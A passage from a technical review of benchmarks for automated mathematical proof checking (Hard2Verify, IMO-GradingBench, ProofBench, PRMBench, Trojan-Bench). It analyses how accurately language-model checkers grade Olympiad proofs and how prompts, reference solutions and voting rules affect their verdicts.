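GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 also checked one another's solutions. Claude's errors were the easiest for all three to catch. Claude was the weakest solver, so this fits the idea that stronger solvers make subtler mistakes. The pattern is less clear for the other two, because GPT-5 got more solutions fully correct than Gemini did, but Gemini's errors were harder to catch.

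Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) provide broader evidence in *Variation in Verification*. They had 15 models solve problems from 12 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and then check each other's solutions. Checkers missed many more errors when the solver was stronger. On harder problems, they rejected more of the correct solutions but did not consistently catch more or fewer errors.

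If this holds for proofs, solver strength explains the missed errors in Hard2Verify better than problem difficulty does. This inference is tentative because Zhou and colleagues used much weaker solvers and judged solutions by their final answers. In their experiments, filtering solutions with GPT-4o closed about three quarters of the gap between Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B, partly because the smaller model's errors were easier to remove.

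### Checking one's own work

In the same comparison, GPT-5 and Gemini both accepted correct steps more often when they had written the steps themselves. Gemini accepted 92.9% of its own correct steps and 85.1% of GPT-5's. GPT-5's acceptance rate varied the least between solvers.

Gemini caught a smaller share of errors in its own solutions than in the other models'. Pandit and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that models struggle to correct themselves. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so the gap must be partly because Gemini's errors are hard for any checker to find. Claude accepted most steps regardless of which model wrote them, so its results on its own work are uninformative. With three models and one solution per problem, this is fairly weak evidence that models are especially bad at finding their own mistakes.

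### Is checking easier than solving?

Pandit and colleagues argue that checking a solution is easier than producing one. They had each model check its own solutions, then compared its "solve rate" and "verification rate" on each one. The solve rate is the share of steps that the annotators labelled correct, and the verification rate is the share of steps on which the model agreed with the annotators. The verification rate was higher on all but a few problems. The researchers take this as a hopeful sign that a checker may not need to be as capable as the solver to identify errors reliably.

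The comparison sets a very low bar. Let $s$ be the solve rate, and let $a_c$ and $a_w$ be the checker's accuracies on the correct and wrong steps of that solution. The verification rate is

$$v=s\,a_c+(1-s)\,a_w.$$

A checker that accepts every step has $a_c=1$ and $a_w=0$, so $v=s$. It matches the solve rate exactly without reading anything. In general,

$$v-s=(1-s)\,a_w-s\,(1-a_c),$$

so the verification rate is higher whenever the checker catches more wrong steps than it rejects correct ones. A checker that misses most errors can easily meet that condition if it raises few false alarms.

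The next table applies this to all 200 solutions, using counts worked out from the published percentages.

| Checker | Wrong steps caught (of 780) | Correct steps rejected (of 1,080) | Agreement with the labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 58.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 79 | 17 | 61.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 341 | 27 | 74.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 481 | 59 | 80.8 |
| GPT-5 | 614 | 61 | 87.8 |

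Llama scores above the overall solve rate of 58.1% although it misses nine tenths of the wrong steps. On a solution where fewer than half the steps are correct, even a checker that rejects every step exceeds the solve rate. A checker can exceed it on any solution except a fully correct one, where $s$ is already 1.

The solve rate is also a poor measure of solving, because Claude got more than half of its steps right but completed only 4 of 72 proofs. Solving looks much harder when measured by complete proofs, but the share of finished proofs and the share of matching labels are still on different scales, since guessing can get many labels right but can hardly produce a proof.

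*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes a sounder comparison. Eleven models each wrote proofs for 31 problems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams and checked 91 existing proofs of the same problems. A model got credit for rejecting a flawed proof only if its explanation matched the experts' analysis. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Own proofs judged correct | Flawed proofs rejected for the right reason | Valid proofs accepted |
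|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 62.1 | 63.7 | 53.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.8 | 47.2 | 96.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 36.0 | 58.5 | 81.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5.7 | 32.5 | 95.9 |

The optimistic view has some support here. The model gpt-oss-120B could prove very few of these results, but it correctly explained what was wrong with about a third of the flawed proofs. It missed or misdiagnosed the rest, so it was far from reliable. GLM-5.2 had the best balanced F1 of the eleven models, 68.1, although six models were better at writing proofs.

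Across the eleven models, skill at writing proofs correlated weakly with balanced F1 (rank correlation 0.21), strongly with rejecting flawed proofs (0.78), and negatively with accepting valid ones (−0.49). Better solvers tended to catch more errors, but some were also too strict. GPT-5.5 rejected nearly half of the valid proofs, and in the full set of 888 proofs, almost all of its wrong rejections were for harmless omissions or notation.

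The sample is small, and Kong and colleagues chose proofs on which another model had given inconsistent verdicts, so these were harder to check than typical ones. An automatic checker also graded the models' own proofs. Still, the results are evidence against using a much weaker model to catch a strong solver's errors. The Hard2Verify scores support the same conclusion, because the weaker critics there accepted almost every wrong step.

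## IMO-GradingBench and ProofBench: grading whole proofs

Labelling every step of an Olympiad proof is slow, and took about two and a half hours of expert time per solution for Hard2Verify. Two larger sets, IMO-GradingBench and ProofBench, give each proof a single grade from 0 to 7, as contest markers do. The grade separates a nearly complete proof from a hopeless one, but doesn't show where a proof goes wrong. Researchers have used the two sets to study how prompts, reference solutions and repeated judgements change a checker's verdict.

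### The scale and the two sets

In an Olympiad, each problem has a marking scheme that divides seven points among the parts of the argument. In one ProofBench problem, from the 2025 USAMO, the contestant must prove that a real polynomial has a non-real root if it has no repeated roots, its constant term is non-zero, and every factor of a certain degree has a zero coefficient. The scheme gives 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case, 2 for a pigeonhole argument, 2 for deducing that two consecutive coefficients are zero, and 2 for showing that this rules out having only real roots. A proof that stops after the pigeonhole argument gets at most 3 points.

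Such middle grades are fairly rare in contests. According to Luong and colleagues, the great majority of solutions get 5 to 7 points if they are essentially correct and 0 to 2 if not. They sort the grades into four bands: correct (7), almost correct (4 to 6), partial (1 to 3) and incorrect (0).

Luong and colleagues' IMO-GradingBench has 1,000 proofs of 30 problems. They chose the proofs so that each grade band has roughly the same number. IMO medallists wrote 18 of the problems, six are altered versions of the 2024 IMO problems, and six are from the 2025 USAMO. Google DeepMind's internal models wrote the proofs during the company's preparation for the 2025 IMO, and human experts graded them. Each problem has about 33 proofs, so a checker that misinterprets one problem can get many verdicts wrong.

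ProofBench, by Ma and colleagues, covers more problems with fewer proofs of each. OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote one proof for each of 145 problems, 435 in total. The problems come from six contests held between 2022 and 2025, including the IMO, the USAMO and the Putnam. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the marking schemes, and experts judged about 85% of them to be reasonable and of high quality. A team of five experts then graded the proofs, using the schemes as guides so they could credit other valid approaches.

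Two experts graded 41% of the proofs separately, and their grades were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. They discussed any larger disagreement until they reached a consensus. They could also see an AI-generated judgement before choosing a grade. This may have pulled some of their grades towards that judgement, which would make automatic graders look slightly more accurate than they are.

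IMO-ProofBench, also by Luong and colleagues, is a different dataset from ProofBench. It has 60 problems for testing how well models write proofs, and the problems in IMO-GradingBench come from its harder half. Naik and colleagues use the ProofBench of Ma and colleagues, but in one place they credit it to Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, who had reused it. From here on, "ProofBench" means the 435 graded proofs from Ma and colleagues.

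### How well the first graders agreed with people

Luong and colleagues gave several models only the problem and the proof, and asked them to choose one of the four bands. The most accurate model, o3, chose the right band for 54.0% of the proofs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for 44.3%. Random guessing would be right about 25% of the time.

They also built a grader from Gemini 2.5 Pro that receives a reference solution and grading guidelines, and its results look far better. Across 14 public models, the correlation between its average grade for each model and the human average was 0.96 on the easier half of IMO-ProofBench and 0.93 on the harder half. Across 170 internal systems, it was 0.87 on the harder half.

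The reference solution explains part of the difference, but averaging also cancels much of the grader's random error. If that error has a standard deviation of 2 points on one proof, the error in the average over 30 problems has a standard deviation of only $2/\sqrt{30}\approx 0.37$. Correlation is also unaffected by constant bias, and this grader tends to grade too high. So the correlations are good evidence that it can rank solvers, but weak evidence that it can judge a particular proof.

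Ma and colleagues report grading errors on individual proofs. Their best grader, ProofGrader, runs o3 five times with the reference solution and the marking scheme and takes the median grade. On average, its grade differs from the experts' by 0.93 points. It is within one point of theirs 77.7% of the time, about 10 percentage points less often than two experts are within one point of each other.

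These errors depend on which solver wrote the proofs. ProofGrader's average error fell to 0.43 points on proofs by two small open models, because about 70% of those proofs deserved a 0 and were easy to grade. A low average error on weak solvers' proofs would therefore be little evidence that a grader is accurate on a strong solver's.

### What a reference solution adds

Ma and colleagues tested each grader with and without the reference solution and the marking scheme. The table gives the average distance from the experts' grades, in points.

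| Grader | Neither | Reference only | Marking scheme only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

A reference solution helped every grader, but a marking scheme helped much more. Without either, the graders scored proofs too high. On proofs that deserved 0 to 2 points, o3 without aids gave 1.7 points too many on average. The error was larger when o3 couldn't solve the problem itself, presumably because it couldn't tell how much work remained. It gave one Putnam proof 7 points and called it essentially correct. With the reference solution and marking scheme, it found that a key inequality fails for some values, and gave the proof 1 point.

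The table probably overstates the value of a marking scheme, because the experts graded with the same schemes. Ma and colleagues tested this by giving o3 the reference solution and a newly generated scheme. Its average error was 1.16 points with a new scheme from Gemini and 1.20 with one from o3, compared with 0.96 with the original schemes and 1.33 with the reference solution alone. The new schemes therefore provided between a third and a half of the original schemes' benefit. The rest came from dividing up the points the same way the experts did.

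Even with every aid, ProofGrader still gave too much credit to polished proofs whose central claim was false, especially if their structure resembled the marking scheme. It also gave too little to proofs that began with a failed attempt and then started again correctly, although human graders would mark only the final argument.

### Partial credit

The hardest part of grading is deciding how much credit to give an incomplete proof. *REFGRADER* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025; a different team from the earlier Mahdavi and colleagues) studied this with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader. The team used human-graded solutions to the 2025 IMO and USAMO from the MathArena platform, after removing most of those that scored zero, and 90 solutions to IMO shortlist problems that it graded itself.

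Given only the problem and the solution, Gemini separated complete proofs from incomplete ones quite well. But it almost never gave less than 3 points, so it couldn't reliably distinguish solutions that made some progress from those that made none. Its average error on the MathArena solutions was 2.32 points, which is worse than the 1.87 points it would have been if every solution had simply received the average human grade.

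Their improved method has five steps:

1. Collect reference solutions from an online forum and group similar ones.
2. Find the group closest to the solution being graded.
3. Break that reference solution into its main ideas.
4. Divide the seven points among those ideas.
5. Look for errors, match the correct parts to the points, and give a grade.

Adding a reference solution without a marking scheme barely reduced the average error on the MathArena set, from 2.32 points to 2.27. The full method reduced it to 1.49, and to 1.26 when the scheme gave points for intermediate results regardless of how the solver reached them. Averaging several grades from the same method mostly brought no consistent gain, so the improvement didn't come simply from using more compute.

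Partial credit also matters for choosing among attempts. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems. When o3 could only mark a proof correct or incorrect, the proofs it chose averaged 2.48 points out of 7. ProofGrader's choices averaged 4.14, and always choosing the best proof would have averaged 4.62. A checker that only accepts or rejects cannot rank the proofs it accepts or the proofs it rejects, which is a serious handicap when few proofs are complete.

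### A strict prompt that costs 27 points

In April 2026, Naik and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller open models as proof checkers, without giving them a reference solution or a marking scheme. They used proofs from IMO-GradingBench, ProofBench and ProofArena. In the first two sets, a proof counted as correct only if it had the full 7 points.

Averaged over three prompts and all three sets, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at its low reasoning setting. The smaller models' main weakness was accepting flawed proofs. On average, their missed-error rate was 13.3 percentage points higher than the frontier models', while the two groups' false-alarm rates differed by only 1.1 points.

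The prompts differed mostly in strictness. One gave few instructions, one included a general grading rubric, and one required a strict check of every step. The strict prompt lowered every model's accuracy, with a drop of 27.3 points for GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort. It brought most models' missed-error rates close to zero, but it did so by making them reject many correct proofs. If false alarms caused the whole loss for GPT-5.2, its false-alarm rate must have risen by about 55 points. Naik and colleagues suggest that a checker working step by step may flag a problem that the rest of the proof resolves.

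A good solver can therefore look like a poor checker because of one paragraph of instructions. GPT-5.2's results under two different prompts differed by much more than the 11 points between the best and worst models in this study.

### Asking the same question three times

Naik and colleagues also measured self-consistency, the share of proofs on which a checker gives the same verdict in three separate runs. If a checker accepts a certain proof with probability $p$ each time, the chance that all three verdicts agree is

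$$p^3+(1-p)^3=1-3p(1-p).$$

This is 100% when $p$ is 0 or 1, 73% when $p$ is 0.9, and 25% when $p$ is 0.5. On ProofBench, Qwen3.5-35B had a self-consistency of 76.8%. A checker would score about the same if it always gave the same verdict on 69% of the proofs and chose its verdict at random, with even odds, on the other 31%.

Even the least consistent frontier model was about 7.6 points more consistent than the best open one. More reasoning made all the models more consistent. But a consistent checker isn't necessarily accurate, since one that rejects everything has a self-consistency of 100%. Self-consistency mainly shows how much of a checker's error is random, and therefore how much of that error repeated runs might remove.

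### Repeating a mistake and repairing it

When Naik and colleagues read the explanations for wrongly accepted proofs, they found two common failures. In the first, the checker repeats the proof's faulty reasoning and approves it. Luong and colleagues give a clear example from their own grader. The problem concerns positive numbers $x,y,z,t$ with $2(x+y+z+t)\ge xyzt$. The solver correctly noted that

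$$x+y+z+t\ge 4\sqrt[4]{xyzt},$$

and then "substituted" this into the condition to get $8\sqrt[4]{xyzt}\ge xyzt$. That doesn't follow. Knowing that a sum is at least as large as each of two quantities gives no information about which of the two is larger. The numbers 10, 2, 1 and 1 satisfy the condition, since $28\ge 20$, but $8\sqrt[4]{20}$ is only about 16.9. The human grader gave the solution 0 points. The automatic grader wrote out the same substitution and called it correct, although it had a reference solution to compare with.

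In the second failure, the checker detects a gap in the proof, fills it with its own argument, and then accepts the proof. For example, one proof didn't finish a case analysis, and GPT-OSS-120B invented the missing justification. A strong solver may be especially prone to this because it can fill more gaps.

### Twelve calls instead of one

To find out whether the smaller models could catch these errors, Naik and colleagues had an AI coding agent search for better prompts. Unlike planted-error sets such as Trojan-Bench, neither IMO-GradingBench nor ProofBench records where the errors are, so GPT-5 Mini first described the errors in 140 flawed proofs using reference solutions. The researchers checked 15 of these descriptions. A prompt got credit only if the checker's explanation matched the description.

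This precaution is sensible because Kong and colleagues found that accuracy on flawed university-level proofs fell by 12.3 points on average when a checker also had to give an acceptable reason for rejecting them.

The search produced 12 prompts. GPT-OSS-120B found the right error in 137 of the 140 proofs with at least one of these prompts, but in only 108 with the strictest prompt alone. Another prompt made use of the second failure by asking the model to repair the proof, and then to reject it if it needed any real repairs. However, the 137 figure shows only that the model could find the errors. In practice nobody knows which of the 12 verdicts to believe, and the strictest prompts also rejected many correct proofs.

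A second search therefore looked for prompts and a voting rule that worked well together. The final version makes 12 calls. Five use the same general grading prompt. The other seven each use a different prompt, such as one that checks whether the conditions of every theorem hold or one that checks whether the proof establishes exactly what the problem asks. The checker accepts a proof if at least 8 of the 12 calls do.

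This can reduce both kinds of mistake. Suppose each call accepts a particular flawed proof 50% of the time and a particular correct proof 85% of the time. If the calls were independent, at least 8 of the 12 would accept the flawed proof 19% of the time and the correct one 98% of the time.

In practice, calls to a model aren't independent, and repeating the same prompt makes them less so. Naik and colleagues compared their method, which varies the prompts, with 12 calls of the best single prompt, choosing the best threshold afterwards. The varied prompts were more accurate and more consistent. Putting all the instructions into one long prompt was barely better than using an ordinary prompt.

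On ProofBench, the 12 calls raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2% and its self-consistency from 76.8% to 92.0%. The researchers had tuned the prompts only on GPT-OSS-120B, so Qwen's gain is good evidence that the method isn't specific to one checker.

The paper's conclusion that proof checking doesn't need frontier models is a little too strong, though. On IMO-GradingBench, GPT-OSS-120B with all 12 calls had a missed-error rate of 14%, compared with 5% for GPT-5.2 at high effort, so the frontier model was still much safer where a missed error would be serious. The paper describes 14% as "well below" 5%, which is evidently a slip.

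### Cheap graders with a reference solution

Grayzel (August 2026) asked a similar question in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, but gave every checker a reference solution. The checkers also received a short general guide to the grades, but not the marking scheme for each problem, and could give only a 0, 1, 6 or 7. A 6 or 7 counted as a pass.

The table shows results for 200 proofs from IMO-GradingBench, 57 of which human graders passed. The balanced accuracies are calculated from the published agreement and F1 scores. Each cost is for grading all 200 proofs.

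| Checker | Agreement with people (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5 | 88.6 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0 | 83.9 | $0.70 |
| Majority of the three open models | 85.5 | 86.7 | $1.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5 | 87.7 | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (default) | 84.0 | 87.2 | $7.07 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.5 | 83.0 | $0.71 |
| Fails everything | 71.5 | 50.0 | $0.00 |

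GPT-OSS-120B did at least as well as Claude Opus 4.7 for a hundredth of the cost. DeepSeek agreed with people slightly more often than the frontier models did, but mostly because it was strict and most of the proofs were flawed. Its balanced accuracy was about 4 points below that of Opus.

Failing every proof would match the human grades 71.5% of the time, so a score in the 80s is less impressive than it looks. On a different sample of 200 proofs, GPT-OSS-120B's grades matched the human ones only 72% of the time at its lowest reasoning effort, about 3 points better than failing every proof in that sample. At its highest effort, they matched 84% of the time.

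The comparison with frontier models is also imprecise, because Grayzel ran them only once and only on these 200 proofs. Grayzel counted a cheap checker as no worse than a frontier model if its agreement was unlikely to be more than 5 points lower. GPT-OSS-120B scored 2 points higher than Opus, with a 90% confidence interval for the difference of −2 to +6. In three further runs on the same proofs, GPT-OSS-120B scored between 82.9% and 86.3%, so its first run was lucky. It still counted as no worse than Opus when Grayzel used its average over all four runs.

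### Why the two studies disagree

Naik and colleagues found that open models scored up to about 10 points below frontier models, whereas Grayzel found that the best open models matched them. Grayzel attributes this to the reference solution, which leaves the checker less to work out. A model that can't solve a problem can still compare a proof with a correct one.

This is plausible, but Ma and colleagues' earlier results only partly support it. Giving both models a reference solution reduced the gap in average error between o3 and Qwen3-235B from 0.95 points to 0.53. But the gap between o3 and DeepSeek-R1 grew from 1.16 points to 1.41, because R1 gained almost nothing from the reference. The models in those experiments assigned grades, however, and a model may need less help to decide whether a proof passes or fails.

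The pass mark probably matters too. If it is 7, the checker has to separate a perfect proof from one with a trivial blemish. Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues say that the choice between a score of 6 and a score of 7 can depend more on taste and the marking scheme than on the mathematics. Lowering the pass mark to 6 removes the need for this distinction, because both proofs pass. When Naik and colleagues repeated their IMO-GradingBench test with a pass mark of 6, most models' scores changed, but the 12-call method still helped.

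Reasoning effort is a third possible cause. Grayzel ran GPT-OSS-120B at its highest effort setting, and the model's score depended heavily on that setting. Naik and colleagues also found that the open models improved at higher effort, but they didn't use higher effort for their main results. The difference in measures can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-OSS-120B is level with Opus on balanced accuracy too.

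Neither study changed these conditions one at a time. Testing the same few models with and without the reference, at both pass marks and with the same effort, would settle most of this and take only a few thousand model calls.

### Majority, unanimity and a single objection

Grayzel also ran the three open models on all 1,000 proofs and compared two ways of combining their verdicts. A majority vote passes a proof if at least two of the three models pass it, and a unanimous vote requires all three. Human graders had passed 341 of the proofs and failed 659. The counts in the table follow from the published precision and recall.

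| Rule | Good proofs failed (of 341) | Flawed proofs passed (of 659) | Agreement with people (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone | 64 | 63 | 87.3 | 85.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B alone | 38 | 120 | 84.2 | 85.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B alone | 16 | 183 | 80.1 | 83.8 |
| Majority | 30 | 107 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Unanimous | 76 | 45 | 87.9 | 85.4 |
| Fails everything | 341 | 0 | 65.9 | 50.0 |

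On the same set of verdicts, the unanimous rule agrees with people most often, while the majority rule has the highest balanced accuracy. Nearly two thirds of the proofs are flawed, so raw agreement favours the stricter unanimous rule. Which rule is better depends on whether it is worse to reject a correct proof or accept a flawed one.

Grayzel predicted that unanimity would beat the other voting rules on the 600 proofs not used in earlier exploration, but it tied with them. On ProofBench, DeepSeek fell from best to worst of the three single models in chance-corrected agreement, and Gemma rose from worst to best. The trade-off between the voting rules stayed the same. Unanimity passed 62 proofs, of which human graders had failed 7, but it rejected 39 of the 94 good ones. Majority voting rejected only 17 good proofs but passed 21 flawed ones.

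On IMO-GradingBench, human graders had failed 45 of the 310 proofs that all three models passed, or about one in seven. Many of these were close calls, since the human graders had given 32 of them a 4 or 5. The checkers weren't allowed to use those grades, so they had to choose between 1 and 6. Grayzel had GPT-5.5 regrade 25 of the 45 without seeing the earlier grades, and it passed 10. That could mean some of the human grades were too harsh, or that GPT-5.5 is too lenient in the same way as the other models.

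The one-in-seven figure also depends on how many of the proofs are good. If only 10% were good instead of 34%, and the three models' error rates stayed the same, about 44% of the unanimous passes would be flawed.

Some automatic grading systems use a stricter form of this rule. Huang, Tang and colleagues rejected a proof if any of several runs of one checker objected, and Kong and colleagues adopted this approach in 2026 for grading university-level proofs. They run their checker eight times on each proof and accept the proof only if all eight runs accept it. They argue that the errors in hard proofs are often plausible enough that only some of the runs will catch them.

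The rule works well only if each reading rejects very few correct proofs. If the readings were independent, each could reject at most 1.3% of them for the eight together to reject no more than 10%. Kong and colleagues had trained their checker mostly on flawed proofs, which tends to make a model reject too many correct proofs. So they repaired about 1,200 of the flawed proofs, following the experts' corrections, and added them to the training data as correct examples.

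## Planted errors and machine-made labels: PRMBench, Trojan-Bench and LeanPRM-Bench

Having experts label natural errors is slow and expensive. A test builder can avoid most of that work by putting a mistake into a correct solution, since the builder then knows where it is. A proof-checking program can also supply the labels if a model writes its proof in a form the program can read. Both methods are much cheaper, but each produces some labels that a mathematician would dispute.

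### PRMBench: altered solutions from PRM800K

*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) starts from PRM800K solutions that human labellers had marked correct at every step. GPT-4o rewrote them to contain particular kinds of error, with a separate prompt for each kind. The benchmark has 6,216 cases with 83,456 step labels. An average case has 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are wrong.

The cases fall into nine types, in three groups:

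- **Simplicity:** steps that add nothing, and arguments that loop back to an earlier step.
- **Soundness:** steps that contradict known facts, contradict another step, use a rule outside the area where it holds, or state something false with great confidence.
- **Sensitivity:** arguments that leave out a necessary condition, and statements with a subtle change that makes them false. This group also has 165 correct solutions, written by QwQ, which test whether a checker accepts different routes to the same answer.

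The main score, PRMScore, averages two ordinary F1 scores. One treats correct steps as the positive class and the other treats wrong steps as positive:

$$\text{PRMScore}=\tfrac12\left(F_1^{\text{correct}}+F_1^{\text{wrong}}\right).$$

The published formula leaves the two weights open, but the published scores match equal weights.

The table shows some of the 25 models, with balanced accuracy calculated from the first two columns. The last two rows give calculated scores for checkers that never read the solution. o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 were tested on only 394 of the cases to save money.

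| Checker | Correct steps accepted (%) | Wrong steps rejected (%) | PRMScore | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 86.9 | 55.4 | 68.8 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 89.0 | 49.8 | 68.8 | 69.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 93.8 | 38.7 | 68.2 | 66.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.1 | 60.5 | 67.8 | 71.8 |
| GPT-4o | 82.9 | 58.2 | 66.8 | 70.6 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5 | 21.2 | 60.1 | 58.4 |
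| Math-Shepherd-7B | 51.5 | 61.1 | 47.0 | 56.3 |
| Accepts everything | 100 | 0 | 46 | 50 |
| Tosses a coin for each step | 50 | 50 | 43 | 50 |

Three volunteers with bachelor's degrees scored 83.8 on a sample of 450 cases, well above every model. A coin toss would score about 43 on Song and colleagues' formula, because only about 16% of the steps are wrong, and every model in their main results scores higher than that overall. They put random guessing at 50 instead, and so conclude that some models do worse than guessing.

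PRMScore also favors lenient checkers. The largest Qwen PRM scores higher than GPT-4o even though it misses 61% of wrong steps and GPT-4o misses 42%. GPT-4o has the higher balanced accuracy. A PRM's results can also differ greatly between set-ups. Skywork-PRM-7B accepts 88.5% of correct steps and rejects 42.7% of wrong ones in one set of figures, but accepts 30.1% and rejects 79.7% in another, probably because the threshold was different.

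Song and colleagues also had PRMs choose among eight solutions to each problem. The rank correlation between PRMScore and success at choosing was −0.05 for seven PRMs on MATH and OlympiadBench, and 0.28 for 13 PRMs on four problem sets. The researchers take the weak correlation as a sign that PRMs can pick right answers without recognising bad steps. That may be true, but the seven PRMs' selection scores ranged only from 72.7% to 75.1%, so their ranking was probably mostly noise.

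### When a true step counts as wrong

PRMBench labels a redundant step as wrong even if its mathematics is correct. The largest Qwen PRM rejected 50.6% of the steps that contradict known facts but only 5.4% of the redundant ones. Its builders trained it to judge whether a step is correct, so it should accept a correct but unnecessary step. Redundancy is one of two simplicity types, which together make up 24% of all cases and lower the model's score for a reason that has little to do with missing errors.

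One of the published examples shows how far the labels can be from ordinary marking. The problem is to compute

$$x=\left(1+\cos\tfrac{\pi}{8}\right)\left(1+\cos\tfrac{3\pi}{8}\right)\left(1+\cos\tfrac{5\pi}{8}\right)\left(1+\cos\tfrac{7\pi}{8}\right).$$

The first seven steps correctly reduce this to $\sin^2\frac{\pi}{8}\,\sin^2\frac{3\pi}{8}$, which equals $\frac18$. The altered solution then takes a detour through the formula for the sum of two sines. PRMBench labels steps 8 to 15 as wrong, but step 9 gives the correct sum formula, and steps 10 and 11 apply it correctly. The first false calculation is in step 12, which replaces $\sin\frac{\pi}{4}\cos\frac{\pi}{8}$, about 0.65, with $\frac{\sqrt2}{2}$, about 0.71. PRMBench also labels step 14 as wrong, although it contains the true remark that the detour doesn't help to compute the product.

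The last step includes the words "the mistake didn't change the value of x", so a checker could tell that the solution contains a mistake without following any trigonometry. No student would write that line, and a model solving the problem would be unlikely to. GPT-4o presumably wrote it because it had just planted an error.

Five volunteers checked 10% of the cases and judged more than 92% of the alterations to be both plausible and wrong. If the rest of the set is similar, up to 8% of the alterations, or about 500, are implausible or not errors. The starting solutions may also contain errors, because some of PRM800K's labels are wrong. *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (2026) explains that if a checker finds such an unplanted error, automatic scoring counts it as a false alarm.

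In October 2026, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues found that four frontier models correctly identified the first wrong step in only 47% to 49% of PRMBench cases, about the same as Qwen3-8B without extra training. The labels probably limit all five models' scores, since an 8-billion-parameter model is unlikely to find errors as well as frontier models do.

### Trojan-Bench: errors that cost a known number of marks

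For Trojan-Bench, Ospanov and colleagues planted errors by hand, starting from the reference solutions and marking schemes for the six problems of the 2025 USAMO. For each of the 48 new solutions, they drew a target grade at random, then damaged the parts of the proof that earned the marks to be deducted.

The planted errors are closer than those in PRMBench to what Olympiad markers look for. Of the 77 entries in the paper's count, 27 are logical gaps, 18 are misapplied theorems and 12 are conceptual errors, such as a wrong construction. Only 8 are calculation slips, 6 are incomplete justifications and 6 are entries for no error.

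Two experts graded all 48 solutions separately and then agreed on a final grade for each. The main measure of agreement is quadratic weighted kappa, which compares the squared differences between two graders with those expected by chance:

$$\kappa=1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}.$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is how often one grader gives $i$ and the other gives $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is how often that would happen if their grades were unrelated. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. A four-point disagreement counts sixteen times as much as a one-point disagreement.

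Even with a marking scheme, the two experts gave the same grade to only 58% of the 48 solutions, though they were within one point of each other on 85%. Their kappa was 0.76.

Ospanov and colleagues tested 20 models, counting the reasoning and non-reasoning versions of a model separately. All graded with the reference solution and marking scheme, and most also graded without these aids. The table gives results for the most common grade over 16 attempts. A positive bias means the checker gave too many points on average.

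| Checker | Kappa, with aids | Kappa, without | Bias, with aids | Bias, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 0.65 | 0.49 | +0.10 | −1.08 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reasoning | 0.63 | 0.42 | −0.54 | −1.35 |
| GPT-5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | +0.98 | −0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning | 0.52 | 0.40 | +1.23 | −0.13 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.48 | 0.51 | +1.35 | −0.25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.45 | 0.33 | +1.38 | +1.58 |
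| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.28 | 0.42 | +2.15 | −1.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.06 | 0.25 | +3.04 | +1.27 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.03 | +3.06 | +0.79 |

No model matched the experts. Averaging the 16 grades instead of taking the most common one raised the best results slightly, to 0.69 with aids and 0.53 without. Both are below 0.70, a common minimum for automatic scoring in education. With only 48 solutions to six problems, small differences between models mean little.

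### How a marking scheme can mislead

The aids helped much less here than they did on ProofBench, where they cut o3's average error by more than 40%. On Trojan-Bench, the average error of the 14 models that graded both ways was 1.99 points with the aids and 2.00 without. The aids did help the models to put solutions in the right order, but they also made them too generous. The average bias went from −0.5 points to +1.5. (One passage in the paper describes this change the other way round, but the paper's tables and worked examples show over-grading with the aids.)

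The way Trojan-Bench was built probably explains much of this. Each flawed solution is a damaged copy of the reference proof, so a checker that compares the two finds that nearly everything matches. When a model fails to solve a problem, its own flawed solution usually resembles the reference much less.

The aids worsened grading most in smaller models. The experts gave one flawed proof 0 points. Kimi-K2.5 gave it 7 points all 16 times it graded the proof with the aids, and an average of 0.7 without them.

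GPT-5 mini made a similar mistake on the same problem, which is about sharing out a circle of cupcakes. The solution it graded links a person to a cupcake if they value that single cupcake highly enough, but a valid proof has to work with groups of neighbouring cupcakes. The solution then applies Hall's theorem, a result about when everyone can be paired with a suitable partner, to the wrong set of links. With the marking scheme, GPT-5 mini withheld the marks for setting up the links but gave partial credit for the later parts, which depend on them. It gave an average grade of 5.6 with the scheme and 0.75 without it, when it had to judge the proof as a whole.

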